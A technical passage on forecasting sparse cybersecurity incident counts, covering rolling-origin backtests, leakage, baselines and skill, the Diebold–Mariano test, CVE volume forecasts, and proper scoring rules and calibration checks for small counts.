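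### Pretrained forecasters on real sparse data

Yim's outage counts are closer to incident data than simulated counts are. Over six years of monthly totals, an early version of TimesFM using the last 7 months of data had a 1.3% lower average absolute error than the best moving average. Using 6 or 8 months, it was slightly worse than that moving average. In the last two years, when outages were steadier, its error was 15% higher. The larger model did best when outages changed a lot, but to benefit from this, a forecaster would have to know that such a period was coming.

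In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether twelve pretrained models, including TimesFM-3, can predict when something will happen. They used five sparse datasets: online purchases, two sets of shop sales, New York taxi pickups and Wikipedia page views. Again, none covered cyberattacks. Each model forecast 64 future days or hours, which the researchers ranked from most to least likely to have any activity. They scored each ranking with average-precision skill, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

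The models were compared with a baseline, a simple pattern from the recent past such as the average for each day of the week. No model's released forecast beat the baseline by more than 0.031, and that gain was for taxi pickups, which have a strong daily rhythm. On a second ranking measure, the typical model did worse than the baseline on all five datasets. For the online purchases, where 87.5% of days had no purchases, every method tested scored below 0.014.

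The median was again part of the problem because it is zero for any day with less than a 50% chance of activity, so it can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. When the researchers averaged each model's percentiles instead, the largest gain rose to 0.057. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal representations usually ranked better than the released forecasts, but the researchers had up to 100,000 labelled examples for training, far more than a list of breaches in one sector contains.

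The test only included periods with both active and inactive days or hours, so it doesn't show whether a model would predict two months with no incidents, which is common for serious breaches. Croston's method and TSB would score exactly zero because they forecast the same number throughout. A constant forecast may still be appropriate for breaches with no reliable seasonal pattern.

TimesFM-3's licence doesn't allow commercial use without a separate agreement, so an insurer might have to use an older version or another company's model.

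### How much a sparse series can reveal

Suppose an organisation has had 12 incidents in 24 months. The estimated rate is 0.5 a month, but if the counts are Poisson, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.26 to 0.87. The chance of two or more incidents next month is 3% at the lower end and 22% at the upper end. A normal distribution around 0.5 gives 1.7%, which is too low even if the true rate is 0.26.

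A count model therefore mainly improves the stated probabilities. It can't narrow the range of plausible rates much, because it is fitted to the same 12 incidents. Halving that range would take about four times as many incidents, or reliable information from outside the series, such as pooled data from similar organisations.

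## How should past forecasts be simulated and compared?

An analyst can test a forecasting method by picking a past date, making a forecast using only the data up to that date, and comparing it with what happened. Repeating this from several dates is called a rolling-origin test. The test is simple to run, but small mistakes can make a poor method look good, and a few years of incident counts are often not enough to show which of two methods is better.

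### Why a good fit to past data proves nothing

A model with more coefficients fits the past better, whether or not the coefficients describe anything real. Suppose 36 monthly counts vary independently around a fixed mean. Using a separate average for each calendar month, instead of one overall average, lowers the mean squared error by about 31% on those 36 months but raises it by about 30% on new months, because each calendar-month average comes from only three counts.

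Random cross-validation, often used in other fields, hides a random part of the data, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden part. Taylor and Letham point out that this doesn't suit a time series, because the order of the observations matters. If the hidden month is a March, the model has already been fitted to the April after it. When the level drifts like a random walk, averaging the months on either side gives an error variance half that of a one-month-ahead forecast and 1/24 that of a forecast a year ahead. Someone relying on this test to plan a yearly budget would expect errors about a fifth of their real size.

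### The steps of a rolling-origin test

Suppose a security team has 60 monthly counts and wants to forecast the total for the next 12 months.

1. Choose the horizon that the decision needs. A rota needs one month. A budget for January to December that closes at the end of September needs a forecast 15 months ahead, and only months 4 to 15 count.
2. Write down the models, settings, baseline forecasts and error measure before running anything.
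3. Choose the cut-off dates. Each needs enough history before it and a full horizon after it. With 36 months as the minimum history, the team could use the ends of months 36, 42 and 48.
4. At each cut-off, refit the model using only what was available then. This includes the automatic choice of ARIMA orders and any rule for removing outliers.
5. Forecast the whole horizon with the model and with every baseline, and save the results.
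6. Score all the forecasts against the same actual counts, then average the scores separately for each horizon.

A shorter minimum history in step 3 leaves more months for testing, but the early forecasts then come from poorly estimated models. A longer history doesn't always improve forecasts. Taylor and Letham give the example of forecasting with the historical mean, which gets less accurate with more history if the series has a trend. If the team plans to use only the last 36 months in practice, the test should use only the 36 months before each cut-off.

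### How many cut-off dates?

The classical test makes a forecast from every possible date. Taylor and Letham prefer fewer forecasts, spaced half a horizon apart, so the cut-offs for 12-month forecasts are six months apart. This saves computing time and makes the errors less correlated.

Forecast errors are correlated when the periods being forecast overlap. Two forecasts of a 12-month total made one month apart share 11 months. If the monthly surprises are independent and equally variable, the two errors have a correlation of 11/12, or about 0.92. For forecasts made six months apart, the correlation is 0.5.

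The team in the example could make 13 yearly forecasts, one from each of months 36 to 48. Together they give only about as much evidence as 1.6 independent forecasts on whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. Three forecasts made six months apart are equivalent to 1.8, and two that don't overlap are equivalent to 2. The monthly version does worst because it counts months in the middle of the test period up to 12 times and those at the ends only once. All three versions use the same 24 months of outcomes, so extra cut-offs can't add much evidence.

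Taylor and Letham tested Prophet on the Facebook events data at nine quarterly cut-offs, with horizons of up to 180 days. Prophet had a lower average percentage error than automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and two other automated methods at every horizon. This was a proper forecast test, but it used only one series, of the kind Prophet was designed for.

### How the future leaks into a test

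Cutting the series at a past date doesn't remove everything that the analyst has learned since. Incident data have several leaks of this kind.

A simulated forecast can use incidents that were added to the dataset after the forecast's cut-off date. In the invented run-off triangle, the dataset contained 20 incidents for April at the end of that month, but the total eventually reached about 50. A last-value forecast for May made at the time would have been 20. An analyst who later simulates that forecast with an end-of-April cut-off gets about 50, because the April count now includes the late additions.

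Saving a dated copy of the whole dataset every month fixes this problem, because each test forecast can then start from the copy that existed at its cut-off. The test also needs a consistent rule for measuring outcomes, such as using the count recorded 12 months after each month ends. Otherwise, recent months will look quieter than older ones.

An analyst without old copies of a dataset can approximate them by dropping incidents with notices after the cut-off, if the dataset gives the date of each notice. This doesn't undo later corrections, such as merging two breaches into one. The date of a download can't replace the notice dates. For example, *Predicting The Unpredictable* (Adegoke, 2025) forecast weekly terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2016 using data downloaded on 8 October 2023. The download date lets others repeat the study, but the download doesn't show which attacks the database had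 recorded by an earlier date, such as the end of 2010.

Taylor and Letham suggest removing dates on which every method failed. This may improve the next forecast, but rerunning the test without those dates leaves out its hardest months. Suppose 23 monthly forecasts have a root mean squared error of 1.4 incidents and one more misses by 38. Deleting the bad month cuts the overall error from 7.9 to 1.4, although the method is no better at predicting such a month. An outlier rule should use only the history before each cut-off and should never remove an outcome from the scoring.

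The same applies to any quantity calculated from the data. Adegoke correctly rescaled the inputs using averages and standard deviations from the training years only. The study also capped extreme casualty figures at the 99th percentile, which is safe only if that percentile was also calculated from the training years alone.

Marking changepoints with hindsight can make a simulated forecast look more accurate than a real one would have been. Suppose a series jumps from 10 to 20 incidents a month and stays there. In a test with a cut-off two months after the jump, an analyst who has seen the later data can mark the jump as a lasting level shift and correctly forecast 20. At the cut-off, though, the jump could just as well have been a temporary spike. A test can include the start date of a new notification law at any cut-off after the law was passed, because forecasters would already have known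 the date.

Tuning settings on the whole series, including the period used for testing, makes the best setting look better than it is. If an analyst tries 20 settings that are no better than the baseline, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing significantly better, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Results from similar settings are correlated, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem. Adegoke fitted the models to the first 70% of the weeks, chose settings on the next 15% and kept the last 15% for the final test. With 60 monthly counts, the same split would leave nine months for the final test, so it may be better to keep the default settings and use all the cut-offs for testing.

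Writing the plan down first also limits this problem. Ebrahim and El-Kotory fixed their plan on 8 September 2026, before making any forecasts, and recorded every later departure from it. The plan didn't specify which results would confirm their hypotheses, so their verdicts still depended on judgement. A security team could avoid this by deciding in advance how much better than the baseline a model must be.

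The training data for TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model, includes Wikipedia page views up to November 2023. In a test with a 2021 cut-off, the model therefore has information from after the cut-off, even if the analyst gives it only earlier counts. Its training data may also include the test series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate pretrained models had never appeared in any model's training data. The safest test uses incidents that happened after the training data ended.

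### Baselines and skill

An average error of three incidents a month is hard to judge unless it is compared with the error of a simple baseline forecast, which takes a few minutes to calculate.

| Baseline | Forecast for next March | Hard to beat when |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | The average of all past months | Counts vary around a stable level |
| Last value | The latest monthly count | The level drifts or has just jumped |
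| Same month last year | Last March's count | The seasonal pattern is strong |
| Constant-rate Poisson or negative binomial | Probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and more incidents, based on the historical mean | The level is stable and the user needs probabilities |

Skill measures the improvement over a baseline:

skill = 1 − (model's score / baseline's score)

This works for any score where lower is better, such as mean squared error. A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement over the baseline, and a negative skill means a worse forecast than the baseline. The scores should be averaged over all the forecasts before dividing, because in a sparse series the baseline's error for a single month is often zero, which would make that month's ratio undefined.

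Skill depends heavily on the baseline. If monthly counts vary independently around a fixed mean with variance σ², forecasting with the last value gives a mean squared error of 2σ², while forecasting with the mean of the past 24 months gives 1.04σ². The historical mean therefore has a skill of 0.48 against the last value, so a model with a skill of 0.4 against the last value would be worse than a plain average on this series. An analyst should report the skill against each baseline, including the one that is hardest to beat.

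### How little a short test can show

Suppose a series has 24 incidents in one year. If the rate doesn't change and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the difference between two yearly counts has a standard deviation of √(24 + 24) ≈ 6.9. The second year would need about 38 incidents for the increase to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even if the true rate rose by half, from 24 to 36 a year, the counts would differ by that much only about 42% of the time.

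Overdispersion raises the threshold. If the yearly counts are negative binomial with θ = 15, the second year must have about 46 incidents to reach it. With θ = 5, it must have about 57, more than twice the first year's count.

Comparing two forecasts is just as hard. Suppose annual incident counts follow a Poisson distribution whose true rate has risen from 24 to 29. A model that forecasts 29 has the rate exactly right, yet a baseline that still forecasts 24 will be closer to the actual count about one year in three. A test comparing their squared errors would need about 18 years of counts to have an even chance of a statistically significant result in the model's favour.

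Scoring monthly instead of yearly doesn't shorten the time needed to tell the two forecasts apart, which is still about 18 years. It gives 12 times as many comparisons, but the forecasts differ by only 0.4 incidents a month, and each comparison is much noisier relative to that gap. The amount of evidence depends on how many incidents occurred and how much the forecasts differ, and dividing the same incidents into shorter periods changes neither.

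### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test is the standard way to check whether one method's advantage over another could be due to chance. For each forecast t, the analyst subtracts the model's error score from the baseline's to get a difference d_t. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

where d̄ is the average difference, n is the number of forecasts and V is the variance of the differences. If the forecasts overlap, V must also include their covariances:

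V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_{h−1})

Here h is the horizon in months and γ_k is the covariance between differences k months apart. With many forecasts, a DM above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a team makes 12 one-month-ahead forecasts. The baseline's mean squared error is 2.5 and the model's is 2.0, so the skill is 0.2. If the monthly differences in squared error have a standard deviation of 1.5, DM is 0.5 / (1.5/√12) ≈ 1.15, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With the same average difference and standard deviation, the team would need about 35 months of forecasts to reach 1.96.

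With few forecasts, the test also tends to find differences that aren't real. A common correction multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/n) / n]

and compares the result with a t distribution, which has a higher threshold. For 12 one-month-ahead forecasts, the factor is 0.96 and the threshold is 2.2. For 13 forecasts made in successive months, each a year ahead, the factor is 0.11. A DM of 5 would shrink to about 0.5, so no realistic advantage would be significant.

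The DM statistic also can't be calculated when the estimate of V is negative, because the formula takes the square root of V. *Forecast evaluation tests and negative long-run variance estimates in small samples* shows that this happens often when there are few forecasts and they reach several steps ahead. Of the alternatives compared in that paper, Coroneo and Iacone's version of the test worked best. It keeps the rate of false positives close to the intended level even with few forecasts. When Coroneo and Iacone applied it to surveys of professional economists, they found that part of the economists' apparent advantage over a random walk was spurious.

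In incident forecasting, one model's advantage over another often changes over time. A trend model may beat the historical mean while attacks are increasing, then lose to it when they level off. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the ordinary test can miss real differences in such cases. The test counts the change in advantage as random variation, which inflates V. Plotting the differences by date can reveal such a change even when the test detects no difference.

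A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Ebrahim and El-Kotory planned to use the Diebold–Mariano test on real data but dropped it, because three cut-offs per series would have given it no power to detect a difference.

### Pooling many series

Testing the same method on many series can make up for a short history. In the example with rates of 24 and 29, one year of data from 18 independent series provides as much evidence as 18 years from one. Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulated 200 series for each process and length, which was enough to measure differences between methods with a standard error of about 2% of the average error.

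Attacks like MOVEit mean that real sectors aren't independent. If the differences d_t for N series have a correlation of ρ with each other, the series are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty sectors with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about four, and however many sectors the analyst adds, the total can't exceed five. Adding years helps more than adding sectors that suffer from the same attacks.

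Pooling can show that a method works well for sectors in general, but that method may still be a poor choice for one of them. The pool also needs to include every series that met the original criteria, because leaving out sectors with no incidents, for example, would favour models that forecast higher counts.

### Cyentia's published backtest

Few providers of incident forecasts publish past results. Cyentia, a cybersecurity research firm, forecasts how likely an organisation is to have an incident in the coming year. Its *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* describes a small rolling-origin test of the model. The firm fitted the same model to data ending in June 2021, June 2022 and June 2023, then compared each forecast with what happened in the following year.

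| Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | The closest of the three forecasts |
| June 2022 | Predicted an increase but missed how steep it was |
| June 2023 | Caught up with the growth but may have missed some flattening at the end |

All the outcomes were inside the forecast intervals. The one-year periods don't overlap, so they count as three separate trials, but three successes are weak evidence that the intervals are reliable. If each interval had only a 50% chance of containing the outcome, all three would still do so one time in eight. At the 95% level, the result is compatible with any true chance above about 37%.

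The misses are more informative. The model's forecasts were too low when growth accelerated and may have been too high when growth slowed, as tends to happen with methods that extend recent trends. A no-change forecast would have done worse in 2022, since the model predicted an increase, but might have done better near the end of the last period. Cyentia gives no baseline scores, so the model's skill is unknown.

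The test also used slices of one dataset rather than copies saved at each cut-off date. If late reports had filled in the months just before each cut-off, the model had more complete data than it would have had at the time. Cyentia calls the results "fairly decent" for a simple model and expects to miss badly in some future year. It has committed to keep publishing the results, which matters more than these three outcomes because it prevents the firm from showing only its good years.

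### FIRST's yearly vulnerability forecasts

Software flaws have a longer public record. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security teams, forecasts how many flaws will be added each year to the CVE catalogue, the main public list. These are counts of known weaknesses, not attacks, and they total tens of thousands a year. Poisson variation is therefore tiny relative to the count, and nearly all the forecast error comes from changes in the trend or in how people report flaws.

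FIRST (2025) forecast 45,505 new entries for 2025, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000. The actual total was within that range, but the size of the error depends on which count is used.

| Source of the 2025 total | Total | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|
| RIA, Estonia's information security authority | 48,176 | 5.5% |
| Implied by FIRST's own score | About 49,180 | 7.5% |
| Computer Weekly | 49,972 | 8.9% |

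FIRST (2026) published the 7.48% error as evidence that its method is reliable, but gave no baseline. The 2024 total of 39,967, reported in RIA's *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*, can serve as a last-value forecast. That forecast was 8,209 too low and FIRST's was 2,671 too low, which gives FIRST a skill of 0.67. This is a good result for one year, although the last value is easy to beat when a series keeps growing. According to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), FIRST still changed its method because the total was at the top of the forecast range rather than near the middle.

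The new method gave a median of 59,427 for 2026 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries by the afternoon of 13 November. If entries continue at the August rate of 10,740 a month (Greig, 2026, *Google*), the year will end near 117,000, just below the interval's upper limit. FIRST's skill against the last-value forecast would then be about 0.16. An interval with the same relative width as the one for 2025 would have run from about 54,000 to 65,000, far below the count already reached in November.

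The median will be too low for the third year in a row, since Quinn (2026), in *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers*, reports that the 2024 forecast was more than 6,000 short. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, three misses would all be in the same direction one time in four. The size of the latest miss is stronger evidence of a problem than the run of three.

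Scoring the 2026 forecast also requires a reliable copy of it. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) compared the first four months with a February forecast of 43,757 for the year and found the actual count 46% above the forecast for those months. But FIRST's published median was 59,427, and SecurityBrief, which names Gamblin as a co-author of the forecast, used that figure in June. If the published total is spread over the months in the same proportions, the count to April was only about 8% above it. Forecasters should therefore save every forecast on the day they issue it, along with the dataset behind it.

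Gamblin also refitted an exponential smoothing model with data up to the end of April. It forecast 65,632 entries for the year, but the actual count had far exceeded that by mid-November. More than half of the growth over the previous year had come from GitHub, which was assigning CVE numbers to flaws it had already published elsewhere. Gamblin expected that growth to level off once GitHub had cleared the backlog, but by August the monthly count in Google's data was twice January's.

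## Which error measures and probability scores suit small counts?

Test results also depend on the error measure. Suppose monthly incident counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5. The table compares a forecast of zero for every month with a forecast of the true mean.

| Forecast for every month | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

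The zero forecast wins on absolute error, although the series averages six incidents a year. On squared error, the true mean wins.

### Why absolute error favours zero

Raising the forecast from 0 to 0.1 increases the absolute error by 0.1 in the 61% of months without incidents and reduces it by 0.1 in the other 39%, so the average error goes up. In general, the median gives the lowest expected absolute error and the mean gives the lowest expected squared error. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) illustrates this with Poisson series that average 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. The best forecast by absolute error is zero for all three, because a Poisson distribution has a median of zero whenever its mean is below about 0.69.

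In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's mostly-zero series, the all-zero forecast had the lowest absolute error but a higher scaled squared error (0.79 to 0.83) than the historical mean (0.69 to 0.74). TimesFM-3's median scored about the same as the all-zero forecast, while the average of its percentiles scored about the same as the historical mean, even though both came from the same forecast probabilities.

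Choosing a model by absolute error can cause practical problems. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) tested forecasts of demand for industrial materials, which is zero in many months. The most accurate pretrained models tended to forecast too little, and using their forecasts met demand less well than using other methods under the same stocking policy. For Croston's method, 53–54% of the absolute error came from months with no demand, compared with about 26% for the last-value forecast. A security team that chose its model this way could also forecast too few incidents and end up with too few analysts.

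### Percentage errors and scaled errors

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual count, so it is undefined if any month has no incidents. Taylor and Letham prefer MAPE because it is easy to interpret, but they add that the choice of measure should depend on the problem. MAPE is a reasonable choice for their large daily counts of Facebook events.

Leaving out the empty months makes MAPE possible to calculate but favours low forecasts. If counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, forecasting 1 every month gives an average error of 42% over the months with incidents, while forecasting the true mean gives 47%. This is because the percentage error of a non-negative forecast can't exceed 100% when the forecast is too low, but has no limit when it is too high.

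The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the average of the forecast f and the actual count y:

sMAPE = average of 200% × |y − f| / (y + f)

For a month with no incidents, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) is 200% for every positive forecast, whether it was 0.1 or 10, and undefined (0/0) for a forecast of zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) point out in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that sMAPE can even be negative. If ARIMA or Prophet forecasts −0.3 for a month with no incidents, the error is −200%, which lowers the model's average error.

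Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to avoid these problems:

MASE = average |y_t − f_t| in the test / average |y_t − y_{t−1}| in the history

A MASE of 2 means the forecast errors are, on average, twice as large as the typical month-to-month change in the history. MASE can still be computed when counts are zero, as long as the history contains at least one change.

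MASE still favours the median, because it only divides the absolute error by a constant. In the Poisson series with a mean of 0.5, the average monthly change is 0.67, so the all-zero forecast has a MASE of 0.74, while forecasting the true mean gives 0.90. An analyst could mistake the 0.74 for evidence of a useful model. Hyndman and Koehler considered MASE the best available measure, while Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, considers it inherently unsuitable for counts. Both views have merit, since MASE avoids dividing by zero but still rewards a forecast of zero. Squaring the errors before scaling them, then taking the square root, solves both problems.

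Neither version works well if the history is nearly all zeros. Suppose a 24-month history has one incident, somewhere in the middle. Two of the 23 monthly changes have size 1 and the rest are zero, so the average absolute change is 0.087. If the forecast is zero and one incident occurs in the next 12 months, the mean absolute error is 0.083 and the MASE is 0.96. If the incident in the history had been in the last month instead, there would be only one change and the MASE would be 1.92 for the same forecast and outcome.

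The small divisor in MASE matters most when an analyst averages scores over many sectors, because the sparsest ones can dominate the result. Dividing by the historical mean count instead removes the dependence on where the incident falls in the series, but that divisor is also small. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, tried several divisors on sparse demand data and found that the average scaled score led to consistent model choices. For a single series, the simplest solution is to report the unscaled error in incidents.

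### Two valid measures can pick different winners

Squared error isn't the only measure that rewards the mean. Another is the Poisson score:

Poisson score = f − y · log f

Here f is the expected count, and lower scores are better. The expected score is lowest when f is the true mean, even if the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution.

*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) uses squared error and the Poisson score to compare five models of earthquakes in Italy. Each model forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the next seven days in each of 8,993 map cells. Almost all the actual counts were zero. The LM model had the best squared error, 0.8407 against 0.8421 for LRWA, a weighted combination of models, but LRWA had the best Poisson score, 2.69 against 2.71 for LM.

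The measures give different results because they weight errors differently. Suppose the true mean is 0.2 incidents a month and the forecast is 0.1. The expected squared error is 0.01 above its minimum, the same as for a forecast of 5.1 when the true mean is 5.2. Under the Poisson score, the penalty for the first error is about 40 times the penalty for the second. The larger penalty seems right for an insurer, which would charge half the correct price in the first case and 2% too little in the second.

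Brehmer and colleagues also connect the choice of score to the decisions a forecast informs. If a precaution costs 1,000 euros and saves 5,000 euros per incident, it is worth taking when the expected count is above 0.2. Squared error weights all such thresholds equally, while the Poisson score gives more weight to low ones and therefore suits rare incidents better. The Poisson score also rules out the all-zero forecast, because its score becomes infinite as soon as an incident occurs.

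### Scoring the probabilities

A forecast of the mean doesn't show how bad a month could get. To compare forecasts of whole distributions, the analyst needs a scoring rule, which turns the stated probabilities and the actual count into one number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast has an equally good expected score. Three rules are particularly useful for counts, and lower scores are better for all of them.

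The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecast gave to the actual count y:

log score = −log P(y)

The ranked probability score compares the forecast with the outcome at every possible count k:

ranked probability score = Σ (F(k) − 1{y ≤ k})², for k = 0, 1, 2, …

F(k) is the forecast probability of k incidents or fewer, and 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if the actual count was k or lower and 0 otherwise. A forecast that puts most of its probability near the actual count therefore scores better than one that puts it far away. If the forecast gives all its probability to one count, the score equals the absolute error.

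The pinball loss scores a single percentile. If q is the forecast for the percentile at level p, such as 0.95, then

pinball loss = p · (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − p) · (q − y) otherwise

At the 95th percentile, the quantile loss is 0.95 when the upper limit is one incident too low and 0.05 when it is one incident too high. Corani and colleagues double these values, which does not affect comparisons between forecasts.

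The table compares a Poisson forecast with a negative binomial forecast (θ = 1), both with a mean of 2. Their 95th percentiles are 5 and 7 incidents, respectively.

| Score | Poisson, 2 incidents | Negative binomial, 2 incidents | Poisson, 6 incidents | Negative binomial, 6 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.31 | 1.91 | 4.42 | 3.53 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.31 | 0.58 | 3.24 | 3.15 |
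| Pinball loss, 95th percentile | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The Poisson forecast scores better than the negative binomial in the ordinary month but worse in the bad one. Only an average over many months can show which is right. If the counts are negative binomial, the log score averages 1.91 for the negative binomial forecast and 2.27 for the Poisson. If the counts are Poisson, it averages 1.91 for the negative binomial and 1.70 for the Poisson. Wrongly assuming a Poisson distribution therefore worsens the average log score more here than wrongly assuming a negative binomial one.

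The ranked probability score barely separates the two forecasts when 6 incidents occur, because both put most of their probability well below 6. The log score separates them clearly, but one surprising month can dominate its average. The score is infinite when the observed count exceeds the past maximum of a historical distribution or never appears in a set of simulated futures. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) recommends reporting several scores for this reason. The analyst should still name the main one in advance.

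ARIMA and Prophet need an extra step, because a normal distribution gives a density rather than a probability for each count. The analyst can count the probability between 1.5 and 2.5 as the probability of 2 incidents, and everything below 0.5 as the probability of none. Another option is the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which needs only the forecast mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Dawid–Sebastiani score = (y − μ)²/σ² + 2 log σ

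The first term penalises intervals that are too narrow for the errors, and the second penalises intervals that are wider than necessary.

### ARIMA and Prophet under different scores

Held and Meyer compared ARIMA, Prophet and two negative binomial models on weekly counts of flu-like illness in Switzerland. Their baseline was a distribution fitted to the counts from the same calendar week in earlier years. They made 213 forecasts one week ahead and four forecasts that each covered 30 weeks from early December. The table includes only one of the negative binomial models, glarma.

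| Method | Root mean squared error, one week ahead | Log score, one week ahead | Root mean squared error, 30-week forecasts | Log score, 30-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2,287 | 7.73 | 8,471 | 8.88 |
| Prophet | 5,614 | 8.03 | 7,627 | 8.91 |
| Count model (glarma) | 2,450 | 7.71 | 5,558 | 9.12 |
| Same week in earlier years | 5,010 | 8.06 | 6,527 | 8.86 |

In the one-week-ahead forecasts, Prophet had a higher squared error than the baseline but a slightly better log score. In the long forecasts, Prophet had a lower squared error than ARIMA but a worse log score. The count model had the lowest squared error in the long forecasts but a poor log score, apparently because its intervals were far too wide.

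Four winters are too few to rank the long forecasts reliably, and the flu counts are much larger than most incident counts. But the one-week result is convincing because ARIMA clearly beat both Prophet and the baseline on both measures. Flu cases this week depend strongly on cases last week, which suits ARIMA and not Prophet.

### Short tests favour upper limits that are too low

A proper score is best on average for the true probabilities, but a short test can easily favour the wrong forecast. Suppose monthly counts follow the negative binomial distribution above, so the correct 95th percentile is 7, and a forecaster who wrongly assumes a Poisson distribution puts it at 5. The forecast of 5 has a pinball loss 0.1 lower than the forecast of 7 in every month with 5 or fewer incidents, and a higher loss only in the rare months with 6 or more. Over 12 independent months, the forecast of 5 gets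 the better total score 46% of the time.

Corani and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a true normal distribution with one whose standard deviation was 15% too small, on 100,000 simulated test sets of each length. The table shows how often the narrower distribution scored better.

| Outcomes in the test | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 91% | 45% |
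| 28 | 38% | 58% | 31% |
| 100 | 29% | 37% | 16% |

The last column uses the continuous ranked probability score, the version of the ranked probability score for continuous quantities. This score was less misleading than the high percentiles at every length.

The average score over all the test sets still favoured the true distribution in each case. An analyst who tests many sectors should therefore average the scores instead of counting how many sectors each model wins. Corani and colleagues cite an earlier study of about 30,000 retail sales series in which a simple Poisson forecast looked competitive for high percentiles by average rank but had a worse average score than most of its competitors.

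### Do the stated probabilities match the outcomes?

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events given a 20% probability should happen about 20% of the time. The simplest check is coverage, the share of actual counts that fall inside the prediction interval.

With small counts, the analyst should compare an interval's observed coverage with its exact probability. For a Poisson forecast with a mean of 2, a nominal 95% range from 0 to 5 contains 98.3% of the probability, so if the forecast is correct, counts will fall outside the range less than 2% of the time.

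High coverage alone doesn't show that a forecast is good, because very wide intervals contain almost every outcome. In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulated series with a jump in level, the classical methods' 80% intervals contained 97% to 100% of the outcomes because the jump had inflated the estimated variance. Averages over several kinds of series can also hide errors. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained about 81% of the outcomes overall, but from 58% to 92% for individual combinations of process and length.

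The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole forecast distribution. It is the forecast probability of a count no higher than the actual one. If the forecast is correct and the quantity is continuous, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that counts can't produce an even spread. For example, if the forecast is Poisson with a mean of 0.5, every month without an attack has a PIT value of 0.61, the lowest possible.

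Kolassa's remedy is to draw a random value for each month between F(y − 1) and F(y), with F(−1) set to 0. A month with no incidents then gets a value between 0 and 0.61, and a month with one gets a value between 0.61 and 0.91. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009) avoid the randomness by spreading each month's weight evenly over its range. The R function *pit_histogram_sample* can calculate both versions.

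The analyst then plots the results as a histogram, which should be roughly flat. A U shape means the forecast distribution is too narrow, a hump in the middle means it is too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are systematically too high or too low. If the forecast is Poisson with a mean of 2 but the counts are negative binomial with θ = 1, the first of ten bars contains 25% of the months and the last contains 17%, instead of 10% each.

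Inaccurate forecasts can still produce a flat histogram. In Held and Meyer's one-week forecasts, Prophet's root mean squared error was more than twice ARIMA's, but ARIMA's histogram had a distinct peak in the first bar and Prophet's didn't. Prophet's wider distributions matched its larger errors. Forecasters therefore look for the narrowest distributions among well-calibrated forecasts.

Calibration checks also need more data than most incident series have. Suppose a nominal 95% interval really contains only 80% of the counts. Over 12 independent months, it misses at most once 27% of the time, so it can easily pass for a true 95% interval. Sixty independent months would be enough to tell the two apart. Over that period, a true 95% interval misses more than six times with a probability of only 3%, and an 80% interval misses six or fewer times with the same probability. Real misses often cluster,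 so 60 months of real data provide less evidence than this. With 24 months, a ten-bar calibration histogram averages only 2.4 months per bar, so a test that short supports at most four or five bars.

### What to report for each purpose

The forecast and its measure should both fit the decision.

| Purpose | Forecast | Main measure | Also report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected workload or yearly cost | Mean count | Squared error, or the Poisson score if incidents are rare | Average forecast minus average count |
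| Staffing for bad months | A high percentile, such as the 95th | Pinball loss at that percentile | Number of months above the limit, out of how many |
| Chance of any incident | Probability of at least one | Log score or Brier score | Average stated probability and the share of months with an incident |

When forecasts are used to estimate workload, the average difference between forecasts and counts shows whether the forecasts are consistently too low. If they are used to set a yearly budget, the analyst should add up the monthly forecasts and score the total.

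The percentile used for staffing should reflect the costs of understaffing and overstaffing. If being one analyst shift short costs four times as much as having one too many, the right percentile is the 80th, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. Low percentiles add little information about sparse series. *fable.intermittent* leaves them out of its comparison because they are zero for most series and models.

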